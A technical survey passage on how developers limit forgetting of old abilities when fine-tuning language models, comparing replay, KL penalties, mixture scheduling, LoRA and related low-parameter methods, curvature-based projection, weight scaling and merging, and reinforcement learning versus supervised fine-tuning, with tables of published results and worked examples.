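A KL penalty protects the model's behaviour on the text where the developer computes the penalty. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this with a bound. For a small enough update, the rise in loss on an old task is, to leading order, at most a constant times the KL divergence between the models before and after the update, averaged over that task's prompts. The bound doesn't include the divergence on the new task's prompts.

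In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) computed the penalty on the new task's answers instead. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on financial questions and measured its old abilities with five general tests, on which the original model averaged 78.0%.

| λ | Financial questions | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4% | 23.6% |
| 0.001 | 73.4% | 23.2% |
| 0.01 | 71.3% | 21.3% |
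| 0.1 | 66.0% | 10.6% |

The strongest penalty did the most harm on both measures. The model has to change its answers to the new questions, so penalizing change there hinders the new skill and does little to preserve the model's ability to write code. The experiment isn't a clean test of that explanation, though, because Chavan and colleagues also put the new model first in the KL divergence, and their largest λ was a hundredth of the one Marek and colleagues used in their maths experiment.

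A developer could instead skip replay and repair the model after fine-tuning. Chavan and colleagues also tested this with ReInvoke, a KL-based repair. Over four domains, ordinary SFT had an average gain of 4.9 pp and a drop of 43.5 pp. The repair cut the drop to 20.6 pp but also cut the gain to 1.5 pp, and it recovered nothing on the financial questions.

### Sweeping λ and the learning rate

A developer cannot calculate λ from ε, so they have to find λ by trial. They can train at values such as 0, 0.1, 1 and 10, score each run on the validation questions, and apply the budget rule of Joshi and colleagues. Suppose the four runs gain 30, 29, 27 and 18 pp on the new skill and lose 8, 5, 1.8 and 0.3 pp on old abilities. With a budget of 2 pp, the developer would choose λ = 1. The loss crosses 2 pp somewhere between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, so another run at 0.5 might gain slightly more within the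 budget.

Marek and colleagues varied the penalty strength λ on small models. With weak penalties, the models always reached the target loss on the new text, but with severe forgetting. Strong penalties reduced forgetting, but models with little spare capacity then never reached the target.

The learning rate belongs in the same sweep. Marek and colleagues trained a model with six million weights on Spanish and found that lowering the rate beyond a certain point took more steps without further reducing forgetting. With replay, a high rate reached the same loss on Spanish much sooner and caused little forgetting. To save time in this experiment, they put old and new text in the same batch and used the plain next-token loss for both.

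Replay adds compute to each step, but a faster run can still save a lot of compute overall. If a rate of 1 needs 500 steps and a rate of 5 needs 100, and replay raises the compute per step by 40%, the faster run uses as much compute as 140 ordinary steps. But the evidence comes from a model about a thousand times smaller than the one Joshi and colleagues used, and forgetting was measured only by loss. Anyone relying on it for a larger model should score the fast runs on the full retention suite.

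If the run at λ = 0 already meets the budget, replay isn't needed at that learning rate. It can still help by keeping a higher rate within the budget. This matters most for a skill like the bar exam, where Joshi and colleagues' SFT runs that stayed within 3 pp gained little.

### How much old text is enough

Developers who have the pretraining data can mix it in directly. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much they need. The team, at Apple, pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights and fine-tuned them on twelve kinds of text, including mathematics, code and emails. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of old text from 0 to 5%, which made 1,500 runs. They stopped each run where the loss on unseen new text was lowest. One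 formula fits the pretraining loss at that point:

L_after = L_before + A · Dᵝ / ((1 + B·p) · N)ᵅ + E

N is the number of weights, D the number of new tokens and p the share of old text in the mixture. The constants A, B, E, α and β differ between kinds of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of new text because the model trains for longer before it starts to overfit. It decreases with model size. A share p of old text has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 1 + B·p times larger. For mathematics, B is 9,135, so 1% old text reduces forgetting as much as making the model 92 times larger. For Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining text, B is only 287.

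With the published constants, the formula predicts these rises in pretraining loss, in nats, when the largest model trains on 30 million new tokens:

| New text | No old text | 0.1% old | 1% old | 5% old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Code | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Wikipedia | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Rehearsing at 1% gives most of the benefit, and Bethune and colleagues recommend it as a rule of thumb. The remaining rise in loss is almost entirely E, which is 0.05 or 0.06 for every kind of text. They attribute E to their fine-tuning learning rate, which was higher than the rate at the end of pretraining, so even further training on pretraining text alone would raise the loss slightly.

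A developer can use the formula to find the p that meets a cap stated in nats. If the budget for mathematics is a rise of 0.08, p is about 0.14%. No value of p meets a budget of 0.05, because E alone is 0.06, so the developer would have to change something else, most obviously the learning rate. The formula's precision is limited, with an average error of 0.49% of the whole loss. For a loss of 3, that is 0.015 nats, which is more than the predicted difference between 1% and 5% of old text.

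A 1% share of old text is only a small amount. One run reached its best point after seeing about 600,000 old tokens. The variety of old text still matters. When there was plenty of new text but only a small stock of old text, the model saw the same old passages many times, overfitted to them and forgot more. The share of old text had little effect on the loss on new text, and when new text was scarce, a small share even lowered it, especially in small models.

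The constants come from models that the team pretrained and then trained further on plain documents. Someone fine-tuning Qwen on questions and answers has neither the constants nor the pretraining data. The formula can save a lot of compute for a company that pretrains its own models. Constants fitted on models of up to 334 million weights and 3 million new tokens predicted the pretraining loss for the larger models and datasets with an average error of 0.83%.

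### DynaMiCS: choosing the mixture during training

A fixed share of old text treats all old abilities alike and stays the same throughout training. DynaMiCS, another method from Apple, measures what each dataset does to each ability and adjusts the mixture to suit. As Gualdoni, Laguna and colleagues (2026), in *DynaMiCS*, describe it, the developer names some losses to improve and others to protect, and supplies several training datasets. These can include general text such as Wikipedia, and need not include anything from the protected tests. Training then proceeds as follows:

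1. Measure each protected loss on the untouched model. These are the reference levels.
2. Save the current weights and the optimizer's state. Train for a few steps on the first dataset alone, measure every loss, and restore the saved state. Repeat for each dataset.
3. Enter the results in a matrix S. The entry Sᵢⱼ is the change in loss i per step of training on dataset j.
4. Find the mixture that lowers the target losses most while every protected loss stays at or below its reference level.
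5. Train on that mixture until the next scheduled update, then return to step 2.

If wⱼ is the share of dataset j, the method predicts each loss after H more steps as

L̂ᵢ = Lᵢ + H · Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ · wⱼ

Suppose a developer wants to improve tool use and protect general knowledge, and has a set of tool-use examples and a collection of web text. Eight probing steps on the tool-use examples lower the tool-use loss from 1.500 to 1.468, which is −0.004 per step. The other entries come from the same kind of measurement. In thousandths of a nat per step, the matrix is:

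| Loss | Training on tool-use examples | Training on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use (improve) | −4.0 | −0.5 |
| General knowledge (protect) | +1.0 | −0.5 |

Let x be the share of tool-use examples in training, with the rest being rehearsed old material. The general-knowledge loss changes by 1.0x − 0.5(1 − x) thousandths of a nat per step, so it doesn't rise if x is at most 1/3. At x = 1/3, the tool-use loss falls by 1.67 thousandths of a nat per step, or 0.107 nats over 64 steps. Training on tool-use examples alone for 64 steps would lower the tool-use loss by 0.256 nats but raise the general-knowledge loss by 0.064 nats.

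If the developer accepts a rise of 0.032 nats in general-knowledge loss, the reference level goes up by that amount, and x can be 2/3 for the next 64 steps. The tool-use loss then falls by 0.181 nats. This uses up the allowance, so x has to return to 1/3 in the following interval. If a new probe shows that tool-use examples have become twice as harmful, at +2.0, the limit on x falls to 1/5.

Sometimes no mixture satisfies every limit, so the software replaces the limits with a penalty on the square of any predicted excess. At each update, it tries 45 combinations of penalty strength and safety margin and keeps the best mixture that meets the limits or, if none does, the one that exceeds them least. The penalty strength is another kind of λ, but nobody has to guess it because testing a value takes a small calculation instead of a training run.

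Gualdoni and colleagues tested the method in 50 scenarios with one to three target datasets and three to ten protected losses, using LoRA. The comparison was with fixed mixtures, and the whole study took over 7,000 runs. Their measure was the reduction in perplexity on the target data, where perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a 10% reduction is a fall of about 0.105 nats. A method scored zero in any scenario where it never reached a point with all protected losses at or below their starting levels. The medians were:

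| Model | Best fixed mixture | DynaMiCS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.4% | 8–9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma3-12B | 18% | 24% |

The zero means that in at least half of the scenarios, no fixed mixture for Qwen3-8B improved the target without breaking a limit. One DynaMiCS run took 1.4 to 1.7 times the compute of an ordinary run, depending on how often it updated the mixture. Updates in the first 64 steps helped; without them, the median for Qwen3-8B was 5.8%.

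Results stayed good with three to seven protected losses but were poor with ten. In one scenario with ten, the method found a solution only for Gemma, mostly by training on general web text. The prediction also assumes that the effects of different datasets add up and stay constant until the next update. When Gualdoni and colleagues updated the mixture only every 512 steps, DynaMiCS did worse than fixed mixtures on Gemma. They also tried filling in the matrix from the dot products of gradients, similar to the one-step formula in the first section. The signs of the dot products gave some guidance, but their sizes predicted the loss several steps later so badly that the method often exceeded the limits.

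The probes only compare scores before and after, so the protected quantity doesn't have to be a loss. In four further scenarios, some limits applied to multiple-choice accuracy. Gemma's target perplexity fell by 9 to 41% on average, although in the hardest scenario two of the three seeds produced no acceptable model.

### What each method needs

| | Self-generated replay with KL | Pretraining text with the scaling law | DynaMiCS |
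|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | None, since the old model writes it | Real pretraining text, about 1% of the mixture | Any datasets that may offset the harm, such as web text |
| Extra compute | Writing the text, a larger batch, and a run for each λ | Almost none per run, but 125 runs per kind of text to fit the constants | 40 to 70% of a run |
| Tests | The retention suite after each run | Loss on pretraining text | Every protected loss at every update |
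| Aiming at a cap | Only by sweeping λ | Yes, for the average loss on old text | Yes, for each protected loss |

DynaMiCS comes closest to the budget rule, because its calculation includes the limits and each ability can have its own. Gualdoni and colleagues set every limit at the untouched model's level, a budget of zero. A developer with a larger budget would raise the reference levels. The limits cover only what the probes measure, and most of the protected tests in their scenarios were multiple-choice, where scores tend to fall least. Adding free-form tests would mean generating and grading answers for every dataset at every update, which would take much more compute than measuring a loss.

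Self-generated replay is the easiest method to start with when fine-tuning another company's chat model, since it needs no old data and works with the search described in the previous section. DynaMiCS is a better choice when several abilities have separate caps and the developer has suitable datasets to mix. With either method, the finished model still has to meet the budget on the retention suite, and it can fail to do so even if training held every loss at its reference level.

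## Limiting how the weights may change

Replay protects old abilities by adding old text to the training. A developer can also let training move the weights only in certain ways or only so far. The most common method is LoRA, which adds a small trained correction BA to each frozen weight matrix. The number of columns in B is the correction's rank. At a rank of 16, the correction can change a layer's output in only 16 directions, even if the output has thousands of numbers.

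### Does LoRA forget less?

Much of the belief that LoRA protects old abilities comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks of 16, 64 and 256, and measured retention with three multiple-choice tests. On about 110,000 coding examples, LoRA at rank 64 reached 41.7% on a coding test after four epochs, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best. The retention score was 50.9% after LoRA and 41.4% after full fine-tuning. The trade-off between learning and forgetting was more mixed than the title suggests. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on code and forgot less, but full fine-tuning had the better trade-off for mathematics.

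Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning when each method used the learning rate that was best for the new task. Liu and colleagues got the same result with this setup. But when they compared the methods across many learning rates, for every LoRA checkpoint they could find a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Lowering the learning rate also makes full fine-tuning learn less and forget less.

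LoRA can even learn less than full fine-tuning while forgetting more, as it did when Marek and colleagues fine-tuned their 205-million-weight model on mathematical text. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for every method, which is low for LoRA, so the run is weak evidence about LoRA at its best. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), LoRA forgot less when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but more when the learning rate was large.

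Other 2026 results favour LoRA for retention. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on several tasks in a row. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 pp with full fine-tuning and 0.6 pp with LoRA. But final average accuracy over all tasks was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA, so LoRA's weaker learning outweighed its better retention. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with other methods that train few weights, each at its own tuned learning rate. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

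### Comparing low-parameter methods

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ranked the methods differently in *PEFT-Arena*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 50,000 worked maths problems and measured the gain on three maths tests and the drop on three general ones. Some of the methods treat a matrix's strongest directions specially, meaning those in which it amplifies its input most.

| Method | What training can change | Gain (pp) | Drop (pp) |
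|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 15.3 | 12.7 |
| OFT, blocks of 32 | A rotation of each matrix, built from small blocks | 11.6 | 2.6 |
| OFT, blocks of 64 | The same, with larger blocks | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | A low-rank correction | 9.6 | 12.1 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | A low-rank correction | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | A correction that starts from the strongest directions | 9.2 | 22.2 |
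| KeepLoRA, rank 8 | A correction kept away from the strongest directions | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| VeRA | Scaling factors on fixed random matrices | 4.1 | −0.3 |

Under a budget of 3 percentage points, the best choice is orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) with blocks of 32. VeRA is the only other method that meets the budget, and it gains about a third as much.

OFT's lead depends heavily on one of the general tests, a set of short factual questions. The original model answered 26.4% correctly. After OFT, it answered 24.7% correctly with blocks of 32 and 2.8% with blocks of 64. This difference accounts for 7.3 of the 8.4 points between the two settings' average drops on the general tests. Such an abrupt collapse may mean that the model still has the facts but can no longer access them.

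Huang and colleagues also ran each method only once, with a learning rate of 20 for all the low-parameter methods and 5 for full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues showed that comparing methods at one learning rate each can rank them wrongly. On a second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, none of the supervised runs would have met a 3 pp budget, and even VeRA lost 6.2 pp after the maths training. In image generation, *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* reports less unwanted change with LoRA than with OFT for at least 23 of 28 objects.

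A rotation might do less harm because it preserves lengths and angles. Huang and colleagues compared the models' internal states on general questions before and after training, first removing any rotation that all the states shared. Models tended to forget more when the arrangement of their states had changed more in other ways (correlation 0.71). Training with PiSSA changed the arrangement most and led to the most forgetting.

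### Steep and flat directions

A low rank limits how many directions an update can use, but it doesn't keep the update out of harmful ones, where the old loss curves sharply. Let Δ be the change in the weights, and measure the damage as the average KL divergence from the old model to the new one on old text. For small changes, the formula for the rise in old loss applies here too:

damage ≈ ½ ΔᵀGΔ

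where G is the matrix of second derivatives of that divergence at the original weights. The formula has no term in Δ alone because KL divergence is zero for identical models and never negative, so the original weights are exactly at the bottom of the valley.

Suppose that one direction has a curvature of 100 and another has a curvature of 1, and that the cap on damage is ε = 0.5. Moving a distance a in the steep direction and b in the flat one does damage of

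½ (100a² + b²)

A move in the steep direction alone reaches the cap at a = 0.1, and a move in the flat direction alone reaches it at b = 1. The update can go ten times further in the flat direction because the allowed distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature. An update can also combine the two directions, as with a = 0.06 and b = 0.8, where the steep part uses 0.18 and the flat part uses 0.32 of the total cap of 0.5.

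Whether the flat direction is enough depends on the new skill. If the new-task loss falls by 1 per unit of movement in either direction, moving only in the flat direction lowers it by 1 within the cap, and the best combination of the two directions lowers it by 1.005. If the loss instead falls by 20 per unit in the steep direction and still by 1 in the flat one, the best combination lowers it by 2.24, so a method that forbids steep directions misses more than half of the possible improvement.

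### CurvDelta: starting from a stated cap

Xiao and colleagues built CurvDelta on this picture. They begin with a constrained problem:

minimise L_new(θ₀ + Δ) subject to D(Δ) ≤ ε

Here θ₀ is the original weights and D is the average KL divergence on a set of texts where the model should keep its behaviour. The cap ε is in nats, so it differs from a budget in percentage points of accuracy. Near θ₀ the constraint becomes ΔᵀGΔ ≤ 2ε.

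For a model with seven billion weights, G would have 49 billion billion entries. CurvDelta replaces it with K-FAC, an approximation that treats each weight matrix separately and describes its curvature with two much smaller tables. The method has four steps:

1. Run the old model on 256 samples of web text. At each position, draw a token from the model's own probabilities and compute the gradient of the loss on that token.
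2. For each weight matrix, record the inputs x that it receives and the gradients g at its outputs. Average xxᵀ over all positions to get an input table, and ggᵀ to get an output table.
3. Split each table into directions (eigenvectors), each with a strength (eigenvalue). Starting from the strongest, mark directions as protected until they hold a chosen share γ of the total strength.
4. Train a correction δ on the new task, and remove every part of it that touches a protected direction on either side.

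In matrix form, the change that the model receives is

ΔW = P_out · δ · P_in

where P_in and P_out are the projections that remove the protected directions. The correction δ can be a full matrix or a LoRA product BA, a version that Xiao and colleagues call CurvLoRA.

In K-FAC, a change that links one input direction to one output direction has a curvature equal to the product of their strengths. For example, a small matrix might have four inputs with strengths 8, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and four outputs with strengths 6, 3, 0.7 and 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the method protects the first two directions on each side, since they hold nine-tenths of the total. The correction can then use 4 of the 16 links, and the steepest of these has a curvature of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, compared with 48 for the steepest link in the full matrix. The method also forbids some harmless links. The link between the input of strength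 1 and the output of strength 0.3 has a curvature of only 0.3, but it is forbidden because its input is protected.

Projecting the correction works better than projecting the gradients because Adam rescales each weight's step. Suppose the allowed direction for two weights is (1, 0.1). A projected gradient points along it, but Adam's first step makes both components about the same size, so the update leaves the allowed space. CurvDelta projects after the optimizer runs, so the final change always stays in that space.

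Write κ for the largest curvature left in a layer, such as the 0.42 above. Adding up the layers gives a bound on the damage:

D(Δ) ≲ ½ Σ κ · ‖ΔW‖²

In this approximation, the cap holds if the sum is at most 2ε. For a single layer with κ = 0.42 and ε = 0.01, the length of the change can be at most 0.22.

The bound assumes that the changes are small, that the layers don't affect one another's curvature, and that two tables can describe each layer. Xiao and colleagues tested the bound while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget chosen facts. In one setting, the measured KL divergence on the text to be protected was 0.013 nats, about a million times the bound. In the closest case, it was more than 2,000 times the bound. The measured divergence rose and fell with the bound, so the bound can help to rank settings, but it can't show that a model is within its cap.

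The training procedure never uses ε, even though the problem is defined by it. The developer chooses γ and the learning rate, and the length of the update depends on how training goes. To meet a forgetting budget, the developer therefore has to train with several settings, score the finished models and apply the budget rule, as with any other method. The projections depend only on the old model, the 256 samples and γ, so every run with the same γ can reuse them. In the experiment on forgetting facts, CurvDelta took about twice as long as ordinary full fine-tuning. In tests on maths and code, it kept more general knowledge for a similar gain.

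### Elastic weight consolidation and gradient projection

Elastic weight consolidation, the 2016 method with a spring on each weight, uses the same quadratic formula with a cruder estimate of G. It keeps one number per weight and ignores how weights act together. Suppose that

G = [50.5 49.5; 49.5 50.5]

The curvature is 100 when both weights move the same way and 1 when they move in opposite ways. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the curvature for each weight on its own, which is 50.5 for both, so it treats every direction alike. With ε = 0.5, it would allow a move of 0.14 in any direction. That move does about twice the permitted damage in the steep direction and is only a seventh of the distance the cap allows in the flat one. The method also penalises movement without forbidding any direction. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies a similar penalty to LoRA's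 weights and reports about 4 percentage points less forgetting than plain LoRA.

Gradient projection does forbid directions. In its simplest form, it stores a gradient o from an old task and removes from the new gradient g whatever lies along it:

g′ = g − (g·o / o·o) · o

Suppose the gradient of the old loss, o, is (1, 0) and the gradient of the new loss, g, is (3, 4). Removing the part of g that lies along o leaves (0, 4), and a step using this vector leaves the old loss unchanged to first order. *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) applies this idea to LoRA by learning each new task in a low-rank space at right angles to those of earlier tasks.

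These methods protect earlier fine-tuning tasks, whose gradients the developer can store. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning*, point out that the gradients from pretraining are unknown, so these methods leave general abilities unprotected. Their remedy resembles self-generated replay. The old model writes artificial text, and an optimiser steers it towards text on which the new training would do the most damage. Training then avoids changing the weights along the gradients from that text.

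### Protecting the strongest directions of each matrix

Orthogonal subspace fine-tuning, which *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) introduced, chooses the directions to protect from the weights themselves. It updates every weight and stores no old gradients. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) describes the procedure. Before each new task, the method splits every weight matrix into input and output directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them (a singular value decomposition). It then runs some text through the model and compares each layer's input with its output. The more alike they are, the more of the layer's strongest directions it protects. During training, it removes from the gradient M the part that lies in the protected directions on both sides:

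M′ = M − U Uᵀ M V Vᵀ

Here U holds the protected output directions and V the protected input directions.

This restricts training less than CurvDelta does. In a matrix with four inputs and four outputs and two protected directions on each side, it blocks 4 of the 16 possible links, while CurvDelta blocks 12. The weakness is that changing W in a direction where it is strong doesn't necessarily do harm. Xiao and colleagues object that such constraints are only indirectly connected to keeping abilities. KeepLoRA also protects strong directions, and in the table above it lost fewer points than ordinary LoRA but also gained fewer.

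### Scaling the update back after training

A developer who has already trained a model that exceeds the budget can undo part of the change. With W₀ for the old weights and W₁ for the new ones, the model at strength α has the weights

W(α) = W₀ + α · (W₁ − W₀)

so α = 0 gives the original model and α = 1 the fine-tuned one. Curvature suggests why a partial retreat can pay. Suppose that the old loss was at its minimum before training, the new-task loss reaches its minimum at the end, and both are quadratic in between. A model at strength α then has a fraction α² of the damage and 1 − (1 − α)² of the gain. At half strength, that is a quarter of the damage and three-quarters of the gain.

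Real losses are less tidy, but Huang and colleagues repeatedly found that supervised fine-tuning overshot a better trade-off. Moving the weights partway back toward their original values recovered general ability and kept much of the gain, while stopping training early didn't give the same result.

The way to move the weights partway back to their original values depends on the method. LoRA's correction can be scaled down, but averaging the original and rotated weights of an OFT model doesn't give a pure rotation. For example, averaging the original weights with weights rotated by 90° gives a 45° rotation but also shrinks the weights by 29%. Huang and colleagues instead reduced the rotation. These are their results for OFT with blocks of 32, starting from a model that scored 35.3% on maths and 47.0% on the general tests.

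| Strength α | Maths | General | Gain (pp) | Drop (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.1% | 48.2% | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| 0.3 | 45.8% | 48.6% | 10.5 | −1.7 |
| 0.5 | 46.6% | 46.9% | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.7 | 47.4% | 45.3% | 12.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 45.0% | 44.3% | 9.7 | 2.7 |
| 1.0 | 46.9% | 44.4% | 11.6 | 2.6 |

With a budget of 2 pp, the fully trained model fails. The highest strength that passes is 0.7, which also has the largest gain. With a budget of 1 pp, the highest that passes is 0.5, with a gain of 11.3 pp. The developer trains once and then only has to test each strength. If the budget falls between the drops at two strengths, testing one in between may give slightly more gain. With a budget of 3 pp, all six models pass but 0.7 still has the largest gain, so the developer should compare the gains of the passing models instead of simply choosing the highest strength. No strength that Huang and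 colleagues tried on the straight line between the old and new weights brought the drop below 2.5 pp.

Some of the variation in the table is noise. Two of the three maths tests have only 70 questions between them, which may explain why the maths score falls at 0.9 and rises again at 1.0. The developer should choose α on validation questions and report the score on test questions.

Using one scaling strength for the whole model may be too coarse. In the OFT model, training had rotated the later layers much further than the early ones. Huang and colleagues therefore scaled back each layer's change to match the layer that had changed least, which needs no search. For OFT, this raised the gain from 11.6 to 12.5 pp and cut the drop from 2.6 to 0.1 pp. For LoRA at rank 8, the gain rose from 7.2 to 9.6 pp and the drop fell from 7.8 to 3.9 pp, still over a 3 pp budget. Scaling every OFT layer by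 0.4 did slightly better on maths than layer-by-layer scaling, but finding that value took a search.

### Merging in a separately trained skill

Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Merge to Learn*, kept the general model out of the new training altogether. They trained a pretrained model on the new skill alone, subtracted the pretrained weights, and added a share ω of the difference to a general assistant built from the same pretrained model:

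θ_final = θ_general + ω · (θ_skill − θ_pretrained)

The experiment used Llama-2-7B, and the new skill was understanding scientific papers. The other two options were to continue training the assistant on science, or to retrain it from the pretrained model on the old and new data together.

| | General tests | Science tests | Gain (pp) | Drop (pp) | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 49.9% | 27.9% | – | – | – |
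| Continued training | 33.7% | 40.6% | 12.7 | 16.2 | 1,005 |
| Retraining on all data | 50.6% | 37.8% | 9.9 | −0.7 | 11,766 |
| Merging | 47.1% | 38.2% | 10.3 | 2.8 | 479 |

The step counts include every version that Morrison and colleagues trained before choosing the best one. Under a budget of 3 pp, merging is the better choice and takes about 4% of the steps that retraining took. Under a budget of 2 pp, retraining is better unless merging with a smaller ω keeps enough of the gain. Morrison and colleagues chose ω by science score alone, so they may have passed over a merged model with a smaller drop. In continued training, they varied only the amount of science data, and a lower learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

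When there are no validation questions for choosing ω, the suggested value is the number of new examples divided by the number of general ones. For science, that is 61,349 / 275,464, or about 0.22. The formula that uses ω also needs the pretrained weights, which some developers of chat models don't publish. In that case, a developer can fine-tune the chat model and scale the change back, as in the previous section.

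Merging several skills at once is harder. Adding science, coding and safety together raised the coding score from 37.6% to 45.3% and the safety score from 50.3% to 84.0%, and general ability rose slightly. But the science score fell from 27.8% to 26.6%, so the model lost the whole gain from its science training. Retraining on all the data raised the science score to 39.2%, but that model answered only 37.2% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, while the merged model answered 93.2%.

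## Training on the model's own outputs, and whether it forgets less

Most of the methods so far train on answers the model didn't write, then try to limit the forgetting that results. In on-policy training, the model learns from its own answers, so the training text stays close to what it would already produce. Several research groups concluded in 2025 and 2026 that this is why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If they are right, a developer could add more of a new skill within the same forgetting budget by training on the model's own answers. Joshi and colleagues countered that much of the reported difference came from the settings used for SFT.

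### Frontiers for reinforcement learning and SFT

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT and reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with mathematics, chemistry and tool use as the new skills. Both methods used the same training prompts. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, the team had stronger models (DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o) write the answers and kept one correct answer per prompt. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, and rewarded only correct answers.

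They trained dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate and other settings. They scored every model on the new skill and on six tests of old abilities, then drew a trade-off frontier for each method. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old abilities hardly moved as the new skill improved. With SFT, those scores fell. They fell most steeply when the new skill was mathematics, and even a small gain there came with a large loss of general ability. The pattern was the same for a model that controls a simulated robot arm, which learned to pick up a can and was tested on its old skill of opening and closing drawers.

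This comparison covers many settings, so a single badly chosen SFT run can't explain its result. The result might come from the choice of example answers, since the SFT models had to imitate another model's style as well as learn the skill.

### KL divergence as a predictor

The best predictor of forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues found for both methods was the KL divergence from the old model to the new one, averaged over prompts from the new task. Measuring it requires no data on the old abilities.

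They tested it mainly on a toy problem, using a network small enough to train hundreds of times. The network learned to label pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. For a digit, any label of the same parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. In the SFT runs, the labels followed an arbitrary rule, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. In the reinforcement learning runs, the network could settle on any correct label.

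Including checkpoints saved during training, this gave about 500 models per method. A quadratic curve in KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and the same curve fitted both methods. Two different SFT labelling rules produced different frontiers but the same relation between KL divergence and forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² of at most 0.58. In the language models, KL divergence had an R² of 0.71.

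A small example shows why reinforcement learning would keep the divergence low. Suppose a model gives four possible answers the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first two are both right. Rewarding right answers equally removes the wrong ones and leaves the other two in their old proportions, at 0.625 and 0.375. SFT on examples that always use the second answer moves the model to 0 and 1. Both models are now always right, but they lie at different distances from the old one. With the new model first, the KL divergence is

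0.625 · ln(0.625 / 0.5) + 0.375 · ln(0.375 / 0.3) = 0.22

for the first and ln(1 / 0.3) = 1.20 for the second. In general, if p is the old model, P is the total probability it gives to right answers, and p* is the old model restricted to right answers, then for any model q that is always right

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p*) − ln P

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the nearest model that is always right is p*. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that a basic form of reinforcement learning converges to the nearest such model, under conditions that real neural networks don't generally meet. They call this tendency "RL's Razor", which is also the paper's title. The proof measures distance with the new model first, while their best predictor of forgetting puts the old model first. In the toy problem, the two orders predicted forgetting almost equally well.

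In the oracle-label test, Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effect of closeness to the old model from the effect of the training method. For each picture of a digit, they calculated the correct labels closest to the old network's own predictions and used them for SFT. This preserved more of the old skill than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers written by a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. Off-policy training can therefore cause as little forgetting as on-policy training if its examples are close to what the model would have written.

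*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), a theoretical study of classification tasks, describes one way that distant examples could do harm even when they are all correct. SFT also fits the style of the examples, meaning which of several equally right answers they use. In a simple model, this can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it rewards every right answer equally. The analysis covers single-token answers.

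### Which part of reinforcement learning matters

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, but it also differs from SFT by learning from wrong answers and often by penalizing movement away from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues used chemistry tasks to test the role of wrong answers. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored them, which amounts to SFT on the model's own latest correct answers, behaved much like GRPO. A method that compared right and wrong answers written by other models behaved like SFT.

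Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models. The new skills were following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Llama-3.3-70B generated the answers for SFT. These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points.

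| New skill | Model | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

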